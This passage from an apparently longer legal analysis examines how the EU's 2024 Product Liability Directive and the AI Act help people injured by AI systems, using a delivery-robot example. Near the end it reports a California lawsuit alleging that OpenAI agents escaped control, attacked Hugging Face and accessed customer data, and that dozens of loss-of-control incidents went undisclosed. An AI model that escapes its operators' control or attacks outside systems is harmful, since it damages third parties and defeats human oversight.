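The remaining route requires her to show that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. Recital 46 gives the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The reasoning resembles that of *Byrne v. Boadle*, the flour barrel case, except that here the judge must draw the conclusion. A witness or a shop's security footage might be enough to show that the robot drove straight at a stationary person. The maker would look for footage of her stepping backwards into its path. The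 recital describes the defect as "undisputed", so a court might refuse to apply the rule to a borderline error of perception, such as a robot braking half a second late.

### Linking the defect to the injury

Once the claimant has proved a defect, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume causation if the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect. Under Recital 47, courts should judge this mainly by looking at similar cases. There may be few earlier cases about delivery robots, but a broken wrist is an unsurprising result when a robot fails to detect pedestrians.

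Product liability makes this step easier than the AI Liability Directive would have. The woman does not have to rule out a steering fault, because software and steering faults are both defects in the robot, and its maker is liable for both. The claimant in the Dutch vacuum-cleaner example would have had to rule one out.

When a maker refuses to hand over its records, the court must presume that the robot was defective, although nobody has shown in what way. But the judge needs to know what the defect is to decide whether a broken wrist is typical of "the defect in question". The court could sensibly presume the defect that the missing evidence was supposed to prove, but the Directive does not require this. A defendant could also argue that a presumed defect has not been "established", though that argument seems weak because it would let a company benefit from withholding evidence.

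### When proof is excessively difficult

Article 10(4) fits opaque AI best. It requires a court to presume the defect, the causal link, or both if the claimant shows that the point is likely but, despite the disclosure of evidence, faces excessive difficulties in proving it, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity.

Under recital 48 of the Directive, the court should consider the complexity of the product, the technology (such as machine learning), the data and the causal link, including a link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. The claimant has to argue that she faces difficulties in proving her case, but she does not have to prove those difficulties. She also does not have to explain what is special about the AI system or why that makes causation harder to establish. Without this clarification, she might have needed a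 machine learning expert to show that she faced such difficulties.

Suppose the maker in the robot case hands over everything. The records show that the robot detected a person in some frames and a shadow in others, and no expert can say why. The claimant would file the records, an expert's opinion that a perception fault was likely, and an argument that nobody outside the company could take the analysis further. The maker would reply that an ordinary expert could interpret the records, or that the braking distance, the wet pavement or her own movement explains the collision better. Her claim fails on this route if the court finds the case difficult but not excessively so, or if several explanations are equally plausible and none is likely.

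The directive does not define "likely". If it means more likely than not, Article 10(4) helps German claimants far more than Irish ones, as the AI Liability Directive's presumption would have done. Recital 48 partly supports this reading, because it justifies the rule on the ground that national standards "often" require a high degree of probability.

The words "or both" in Article 10(4) mean that a court could have to presume both defect and causation even when it is unlikely that both are true. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the robot was defective and, given a defect, a 60% chance that the defect caused the injury. Each point is likely on its own, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. Courts that assess each element separately under the ordinary standard can reach the same result, but Article 10(4) extends it to countries where the higher standard used to prevent it.

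### Rebuttal and defences

The defendant can rebut any presumption in Article 10 and contest the facts that triggered it. For example, the robot maker might rerun the recorded scene with a model that detects the woman in every frame. If the robot still hits her because she stepped out too late for it to stop, the perception fault did not cause the injury.

Even if she proves everything, the maker can rely on the defences in Article 11, which it must prove. It is normally not liable if the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Article 11(2) removes this defence when the defect comes from software, an update or the lack of a necessary safety update, provided the cause was within the maker's control. A maker that can still send updates to the robot still controls it. This solves a problem from the stroller case, in which the family might have had to show when the flaw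 entered the system.

If the delivery company ignored an available update, the maker's liability seems to depend on when the robot became defective. The maker remains fully liable if the robot was already defective when sold, because Article 13 does not let a third party's failure reduce the maker's liability. If a new security weakness appeared later and the maker supplied a fix in time, recital 51 indicates the maker is not liable for the missing update.

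The state-of-the-art defence protects a company that proves nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, whether or not the company had that knowledge. If the manufacturer still controls the product after the sale, the relevant period lasts until that control ends, so it has to keep up with new research. Engineers have known for years that vision models fail on unusual images, which should make the defence difficult for the robot maker. The maker may still argue that nobody could have found this particular weakness among the countless scenes a robot can encounter. Article 18 lets countries keep existing rules that exclude the defence, or introduce new ones for specific categories of products on public-interest grounds.

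### Liability along the supply chain

If the vision model was defective, its supplier, the robot maker and the importer are all liable. Article 12 makes them jointly and severally liable, so the woman can recover the full amount from whichever company can pay. The companies can then divide the cost among themselves. The robot maker can agree in advance not to seek any of the money from a small software firm, but that agreement does not affect the victim's claim.

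The supplier has a defence if it proves that the defect came from the robot's design or from the robot maker's instructions, such as an instruction to raise the confidence threshold for obstacles. This defence would not weaken the woman's claim against the robot maker. She has less need of doctrines like *Summers v. Tice* because the robot maker is liable for the robot's parts, so she does not have to work out which one failed.

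A vandal's stickers would not reduce the companies' liability either if the robot was defective because stickers could fool it. But if the claimant had carelessly walked into the road while looking at her phone, the court could reduce or refuse her compensation.

### AI Act records as evidence

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep the records that would be most useful to a claimant. Article 11 requires technical documentation of how the provider designed, trained and tested the system, which would help the woman show that the robot was generally unsafe. Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically while it runs, and these logs would help her show what happened on the day.

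Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but providers and deployers need to keep the logs under their control for only six months, unless the system's purpose or another law requires longer. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, did not change these periods. The logs could therefore be deleted long before a claimant's deadline to sue under the Product Liability Directive, which is three years from the day she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and whom to sue.

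A breach of the AI Act can trigger the presumption in Article 10(2)(b) only if the requirement breached concerns product safety and is intended to protect against the damage that occurred. Requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity should qualify in an injury case, since the amending law describes the AI Act as protecting health and safety. Logging requirements should qualify too, because recital 46 of the Product Liability Directive includes products that lack the logging equipment the law requires. The technical documentation requirement is more doubtful, because the documentation's stated purpose is to show regulators that the system complies. A deployer's breach, such as failing to monitor the robot, does not show that the product itself failed to meet a requirement.

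A claimant might not have to prove the breach if a regulator has already found one. The EU law amending the AI Act requires the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, to publish the main content of its decisions that a company broke the Act. But the Office supervises only some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model and those built into very large online platforms. It can also close a case by accepting a company's promises, which would leave claimants without a finding of a breach.

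### The high-risk duties start later

The amending law postponed the duties for high-risk systems because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. The later date probably matters more for product liability, because most of the damage the directive covers is physical.

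Victims will thus be able to use the new directive for almost a year before the first set of duties starts and for nearly 20 months before the second. During that time, they cannot prove a defect by showing that a system does not meet the AI Act's high-risk requirements, and companies do not yet have to keep the logs and documentation specified in those requirements. Victims can still rely on other safety laws, on an obvious malfunction, or on Article 10(4).

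For many systems the gap will last longer. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. An AI medical device launched in July 2028 could still be on sale in 2035 without meeting those duties, although it would have to meet the rules for medical devices.

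The delivery robot is probably machinery, which the amending law removes from most of the AI Act. The law requires the Commission to add equivalent requirements to the EU's machinery rules by 2 August 2028. These will include creating and retaining logs, but only for high-risk AI, such as AI that performs a safety function in a machine that needs an outside safety assessment. Obstacle detection could well qualify. The woman injured in June 2027 cannot use these new requirements and would have to rely on the general machinery rules that applied when the robot was sold, and on whatever recordings the companies chose to keep.

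### Which products the directive covers

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction to the European Union's text changed the date from 9 December, which had left products sold on that day under neither the old law nor the new one.

Older products remain under the 1985 directive, which has no comparable rules on disclosure or presumptions. The applicable directive depends on when the product went on the market, not when the accident happened, so a robot released in November 2026 would stay under the old rules even if it hit someone in 2029. However, Recital 40 treats a product as newly made available when an update, or the continuous learning of an AI system, modifies it substantially, which a minor bug fix would not do. A claimant could argue that a substantial update brought an older robot under the new rules.

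Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Januschewsky reports that Germany's Bundestag passed its law on 8 October and that it appeared in the official gazette on 27 October. In Austria, the justice ministry's draft reached parliament on 23 October and the consultation closed on 12 November, but the government had still not introduced a bill by 4 December.

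The delay matters because a directive does not by itself create duties for private companies. Until Austria passes its law, an Austrian victim generally cannot use Articles 9 and 10 against a manufacturer. After the deadline, Austrian judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and the victim may be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay, but both routes are harder for the victim than relying on a statute.

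## Do presumptions help claimants more than the alternatives would?

No court has applied the new presumptions to an AI system, because the 2024 Product Liability Directive does not yet cover any product on the market. The debate over whether presumptions will work therefore relies on legal analysis, economic models and comparisons with other laws.

The closest evidence comes from the 1985 product liability directive. Bertolini reports that few victims sued under it and even fewer won, and attributes this mainly to the cost of litigation. This is weak evidence against the new rules, since the 1985 directive contained no comparable disclosure rules or presumptions. But Bertolini adds that victims did badly even though national judges often drew similar inferences without such presumptions.

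### Proving the facts that trigger a presumption

A presumption helps a claimant only if its conditions are easier to prove than the presumed fact. *The European AI Liability Directives* (Hacker, 2023) tests the Commission's 2022 proposals on a hypothetical bank robbery. The bank runs face recognition software on its security footage, and the software wrongly identifies a customer, Ms Smith, as the robber. The bank freezes her accounts, so she misses payments and loses her home. Only a quarter of the images in the software's training data showed women.

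Hacker thinks Ms Smith would have a good chance against the developer under the product liability rules. The court would presume a defect if the developer refused to disclose its training data, and her expert would probably find the imbalance in the data if it complied. She could also argue that naming the wrong person is an obvious malfunction. The example overstates her chances, though, because the directive does not cover purely financial losses like hers. Hacker complains that this exclusion defeats the rules in employment, credit and insurance, where AI mostly causes financial harm.

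Her case is also easy because anyone can check a face against a name. A credit score or a prediction of job performance usually has no visible right answer, so Hacker expects claimants to struggle to show any error, let alone an obvious one. They could instead try to prove a breach of a safety requirement, but the company usually holds the evidence. Discrimination law already eases the burden of proof, and Hacker reports that claimants often still can't meet it.

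The best reply is that disclosure is meant to supply the missing facts, and that under Article 10(4), the rule on excessive difficulties, the claimant needs to show only that a defect is likely and does not have to prove a breach. But she cannot get disclosure until she has made her claim plausible. Hacker would lower this threshold so that anyone except a competitor of the company would need to show only that they suffered damage and that an AI system was involved. He would also extend disclosure to records the law required the company to keep. A company that had failed to keep its logs could then face a presumption for not producing them.

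MediaLaws' *Exploring the AI Liability Directive* reports that Hacker's 2024 study for the European Parliament, *Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules*, also suggested the lower threshold. The MediaLaws piece objects that a claimant with no competing business today could start one later, and recommends strict limits on reusing what a company discloses.

### Paying for experts

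Disclosure can give a claimant more evidence than she can use. Hacker points out that a company does better to hand over some evidence than to refuse and face a presumption, so it has a reason to give her large amounts of inconclusive data. She then has to pay an expert before she knows whether the files contain anything useful. Suppose the pedestrian's claim against the robot maker is worth €15,000 and an expert would charge €10,000 (both figures are invented). A sensible lawyer might advise her not to sue, even if her case were good.

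The final directive partly meets this objection. Hacker had asked for evidence that a lawyer without a strong technical background could understand. Courts can now order companies to present evidence in an accessible form, but if the defendant writes a summary, somebody still has to check it.

Presumptions also move some of the cost of gathering evidence to the company. Hay and Spier (1997) argue that a well-placed burden of proof may minimise what the parties spend on it. The robot's maker can rerun the collision on its own model far more cheaply than an outsider who has never seen the code could.

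Bertolini still doubts that the new rules will make suing cheaper, because the claimant may have to litigate over disclosure before she can argue her case. Bertolini would ideally give class actions a prominent role, since they spread the cost. Class actions suit AI well. As Hacker notes, a design error normally affects every copy of a model, so one expert report could serve hundreds of claimants.

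### Judges' discretion and the defendant's reply

Bertolini objects to Article 10(4) mainly because it leaves the meaning of "excessive difficulties" and "likely" to individual judges. A generous court could presume both the defect and the causal link, so that the claimant would have to fully prove only her damage, while a strict court could reject the same claim. Claimants would not know whether suing was worth the risk, and companies would find it hard to insure themselves.

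Bertolini warns that in some cases the rule could amount to absolute liability, which allows no defence. The warning goes too far, because the defendant can rebut every presumption and keeps the defences in Article 11. It is also hard to reconcile with Bertolini's complaint that the directive mostly codifies what judges already did. If that is true, insurers have years of decisions to work from. The EU's Court of Justice can also clarify both terms when national judges refer cases to it, though this may take years. Until then, the uncertainty will probably hurt victims more than companies, because a company can spread its losses over many cases and a victim usually has only one.

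The company also has an advantage when it tries to rebut a presumption, because it knows the system. A developer could argue that even an excellent model might have misidentified Ms Smith, because every machine learning model makes some mistakes. Hacker warns against this argument, which would make the presumption of causation useless in almost every machine learning case if courts accepted it.

An actual experiment deserves more weight, but training the same model twice can produce different answers in a borderline case. A developer that retrained it 20 times could show the court only the results that helped, so the judge could order it to disclose all 20. Some rebuttals should succeed, because under a fault-based rule a developer whose mistake made no difference should not have to pay.

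### When careful companies pay

Wide presumptions could also make companies liable even when they took proper care. *Increasing Systemic Legal Risks in the EU*, a paper from the think tank ECIPE, predicted that the proposed product liability rules would reduce the output of technology-intensive industries and might force some companies to stop supplying the EU. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2011) describes a more general trade-off between deterring harm and discouraging useful activity.

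Suppose, for example, that each delivery robot has a 1% chance of causing €100,000 of harm during its working life. A precaution costing €500 per robot cuts the chance to 0.2%. The expected harm falls by €800, from €1,000 to €200, so the precaution is worth taking.

Let *p* be the share of harms for which courts make careless companies pay, and *q* the share for which they make careful companies pay. A careless company expects to pay 1,000*p* per robot. A careful one expects to pay 500 + 200*q*, including the precaution. Taking the precaution is therefore cheaper for the company when

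1,000*p* − 200*q* > 500.

If carelessness is hard to prove, *p* might be 0.4 and *q* zero. The precaution then saves the company only €400 in compensation, so the company does not take it. Presumptions that raise *p* to 0.8 and *q* to 0.2 increase the saving to €760, and the company takes the precaution even though careful companies now sometimes pay. Mistakenly holding careful companies liable weakens the incentive only slightly, because they cause only a fifth as much harm. A wider presumption would make precaution less attractive only if it raised *q* by more than five times as much as it raised *p*.

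Under strict liability, *q* equals *p*, because a company's care does not affect whether it pays for a given harm. The condition becomes 800*p* > 500, so the precaution saves the company money only if more than 62.5% of victims recover compensation. If fewer do, strict liability would not make this company careful either.

The table applies these rules to 10,000 robots.

| Rule | *p* | *q* | Compensation saved per robot by taking the precaution | Precaution taken? | Victims | Victims compensated |
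|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault, hard to prove | 0.4 | 0 | €400 | No | 100 | 40 |
| Fault, with wide presumptions | 0.8 | 0.2 | €760 | Yes | 20 | 4 |
| Strict liability, 40% of victims recover | 0.4 | 0.4 | €320 | No | 100 | 40 |
| Strict liability, all victims recover | 1 | 1 | €800 | Yes | 20 | 20 |

Wide presumptions and fully enforced strict liability prevent the same 80 accidents. But under the presumptions, 16 of the 20 people who are still harmed get no compensation, because the company that harmed them was careful.

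Making careful companies pay is sometimes justified. Each careful robot costs society €700, the €500 precaution plus €200 of expected harm. The company bears all of this under full strict liability, but only €540 under the presumptions. A robot that earns €600 before these costs would therefore stay on sale under the presumptions, although it costs society more than it earns. Strict liability would take it off the market, which would be a loss only if the robot brought benefits that the company could not charge for, such as another €300 of value to its customers. Medical AI may well bring such benefits.

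The example assumes that the company can afford to pay, that suing costs nothing and that companies respond to liability. Bertolini doubts the last assumption, finding no evidence that product liability increased spending on safety and giving more credit to safety regulation and reputation. If Bertolini is right, compensation matters more than incentives, which favours strict liability. But strict liability may weaken the effect of reputation because, as Deffains and Fluet (2012) point out, a judgment under it shows only that the defendant caused harm, not that it was careless.

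### What strict liability would change

Hacker considers the strict liability in the product liability directive largely a fiction, because a court that finds a design defective has to decide that the company should have designed it better, which is close to finding fault. In 2023 Hacker proposed liability without proof of fault or defect for high-risk AI that should cause no harm when it works properly, such as self-driving cars and medical AI. A cap on compensation would make the risk easier to insure.

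Hacker would keep rebuttable presumptions for AI that harms some people even when it works perfectly. Recruitment software has to reject most applicants, and strict liability could make the company that owns it compensate people who were not qualified for the job. Under his proposal, the court would presume a defect or fault and the causal link, and the company could rebut this by showing that the software had worked properly.

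This distinction answers the strongest objection to strict liability for decisions. The plan's use of only presumptions for smaller companies is harder to defend, because a patient's rights could then depend on the size of the company that made the software.

The 2024 study criticised the Commission for analysing the costs and benefits of strict liability too briefly, and recommended a regulation covering software in general. Accounts of its position on strict liability differ. The Parliament's abstract mentions only a discussion of a mixed system, whereas McCann FitzGerald's *The Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive* lists strict liability for high-risk AI among the recommendations. MediaLaws criticises the study for setting out the benefits and risks without explaining how to balance them.

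Bertolini would go further and make a single operator strictly liable, namely whoever controls the high-risk system and profits from its use. That operator could then recover money from its suppliers. Bertolini's second choice would be a new fault-based rule for high-risk AI. Bertolini ranked the unchanged AI Liability Directive below having no directive, because the directive would leave national laws just as fragmented and make better legislation harder to pass.

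This rule would help most in accidents like those with the stroller and the delivery robot, where the victim can easily prove that the robot caused the injury. It would help less in other cases, such as when diagnostic software misses a tumour. Bertolini argues that this is poor performance rather than a lack of safety, so it may not count as a defect under the 2024 directive, although courts could stretch the definition. Under strict liability, the patient would not have to prove a defect, but would still have to prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped. Bertolini's claim that strict liability would make disclosure and presumptions largely redundant is therefore too strong for medical cases.

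Who pays also matters. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, modelled a professional who uses AI and can check its output at some cost. User liability gives the best incentives to check, but only developer liability encourages the developer to invest in accuracy. They found user liability preferable only when checking is critical, and developer liability preferable once the technology is accurate enough. Bertolini's operator resembles the user in this model, so the right to recover money from suppliers would be essential to keep pressure on developers.

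Strict liability is easier to insure than a presumption, because a company that knows it will pay for every injury can estimate its costs from the number of injuries. Under Article 10(4), it must also predict how judges will decide. The evidence on innovation is thinner. MediaLaws reports that the 2024 study warned strict liability could lead to fewer useful AI products, especially from small companies, and more vexatious lawsuits. These risks are plausible, but presumptions could cause them too.

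### American discovery

The United States has no general presumption for AI harm, but it gives claimants much better access to evidence. Once a lawsuit begins, the parties can normally demand any relevant material proportionate to the case, question each other's engineers under oath, and obtain documents from third parties. The injured pedestrian could therefore get the robot's recordings from the delivery company without suing it, which Article 9 does not allow. Courts can issue protective orders for trade secrets. If a company disobeys a discovery order, a federal judge can treat the disputed facts as established, which has much the same effect as the European presumption.

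American lawyers often work for a share of the compensation and pay for experts in advance, and the losing side does not usually pay the winner's lawyers. This largely solves the problem of paying for experts when someone has died or been seriously injured. It does little for a €15,000 claim, because a lawyer's one-third share would not cover the work. Juries also decide many of these cases, which makes the outcome harder to predict and may encourage companies to settle.

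Discovery does not remove the burden of proof. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that AI's complexity can leave the facts too unclear for a claimant to prove negligence. Product liability is nominally strict, but for a faulty design the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design existed. Internal emails about a safer version that the company rejected would be ideal evidence, and an American claimant has a better chance of finding them. But Bertolini considers the tens of thousands of American product liability cases harmful to industry and does not recommend copying the system.

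To win a product liability claim over a child's death, a parent must show that a chatbot's design was defective or its warnings inadequate, and that this contributed to the death. Discovery of internal safety tests and warnings from staff could help prove the defect, but would reveal much less about why a particular child died. Florida's lawsuit over ChatGPT alleges that OpenAI suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If a court accepts this, families could use those warnings in their own cases.

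California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges unfair business practices and a public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. It wants court orders, surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 per violation. It is not claiming damages for individual victims, so it does not have to prove what each of them lost.

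The most useful evidence so far came from the state's investigation, not from discovery. OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but acknowledged more than 80 to investigators. Even so, Attorney General Rob Bonta said the company had not provided the details his office requested, according to Slashdot's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face, Other AI Model Loss of Control* (2026). A private claimant would have had no power to demand these figures before suing.

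The earlier incidents could help a victim show that OpenAI should have expected the attack, which California calls "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem that "every major AI lab" faces (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). This might help it argue that its precautions were normal for the industry, though normal precautions can still be careless.

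Hugging Face said the agents accessed five customer datasets. An American customer who suffered a loss could sue and request OpenAI's records of all 80 incidents. A European company in the same position would depend on whatever disclosure its national courts allow.
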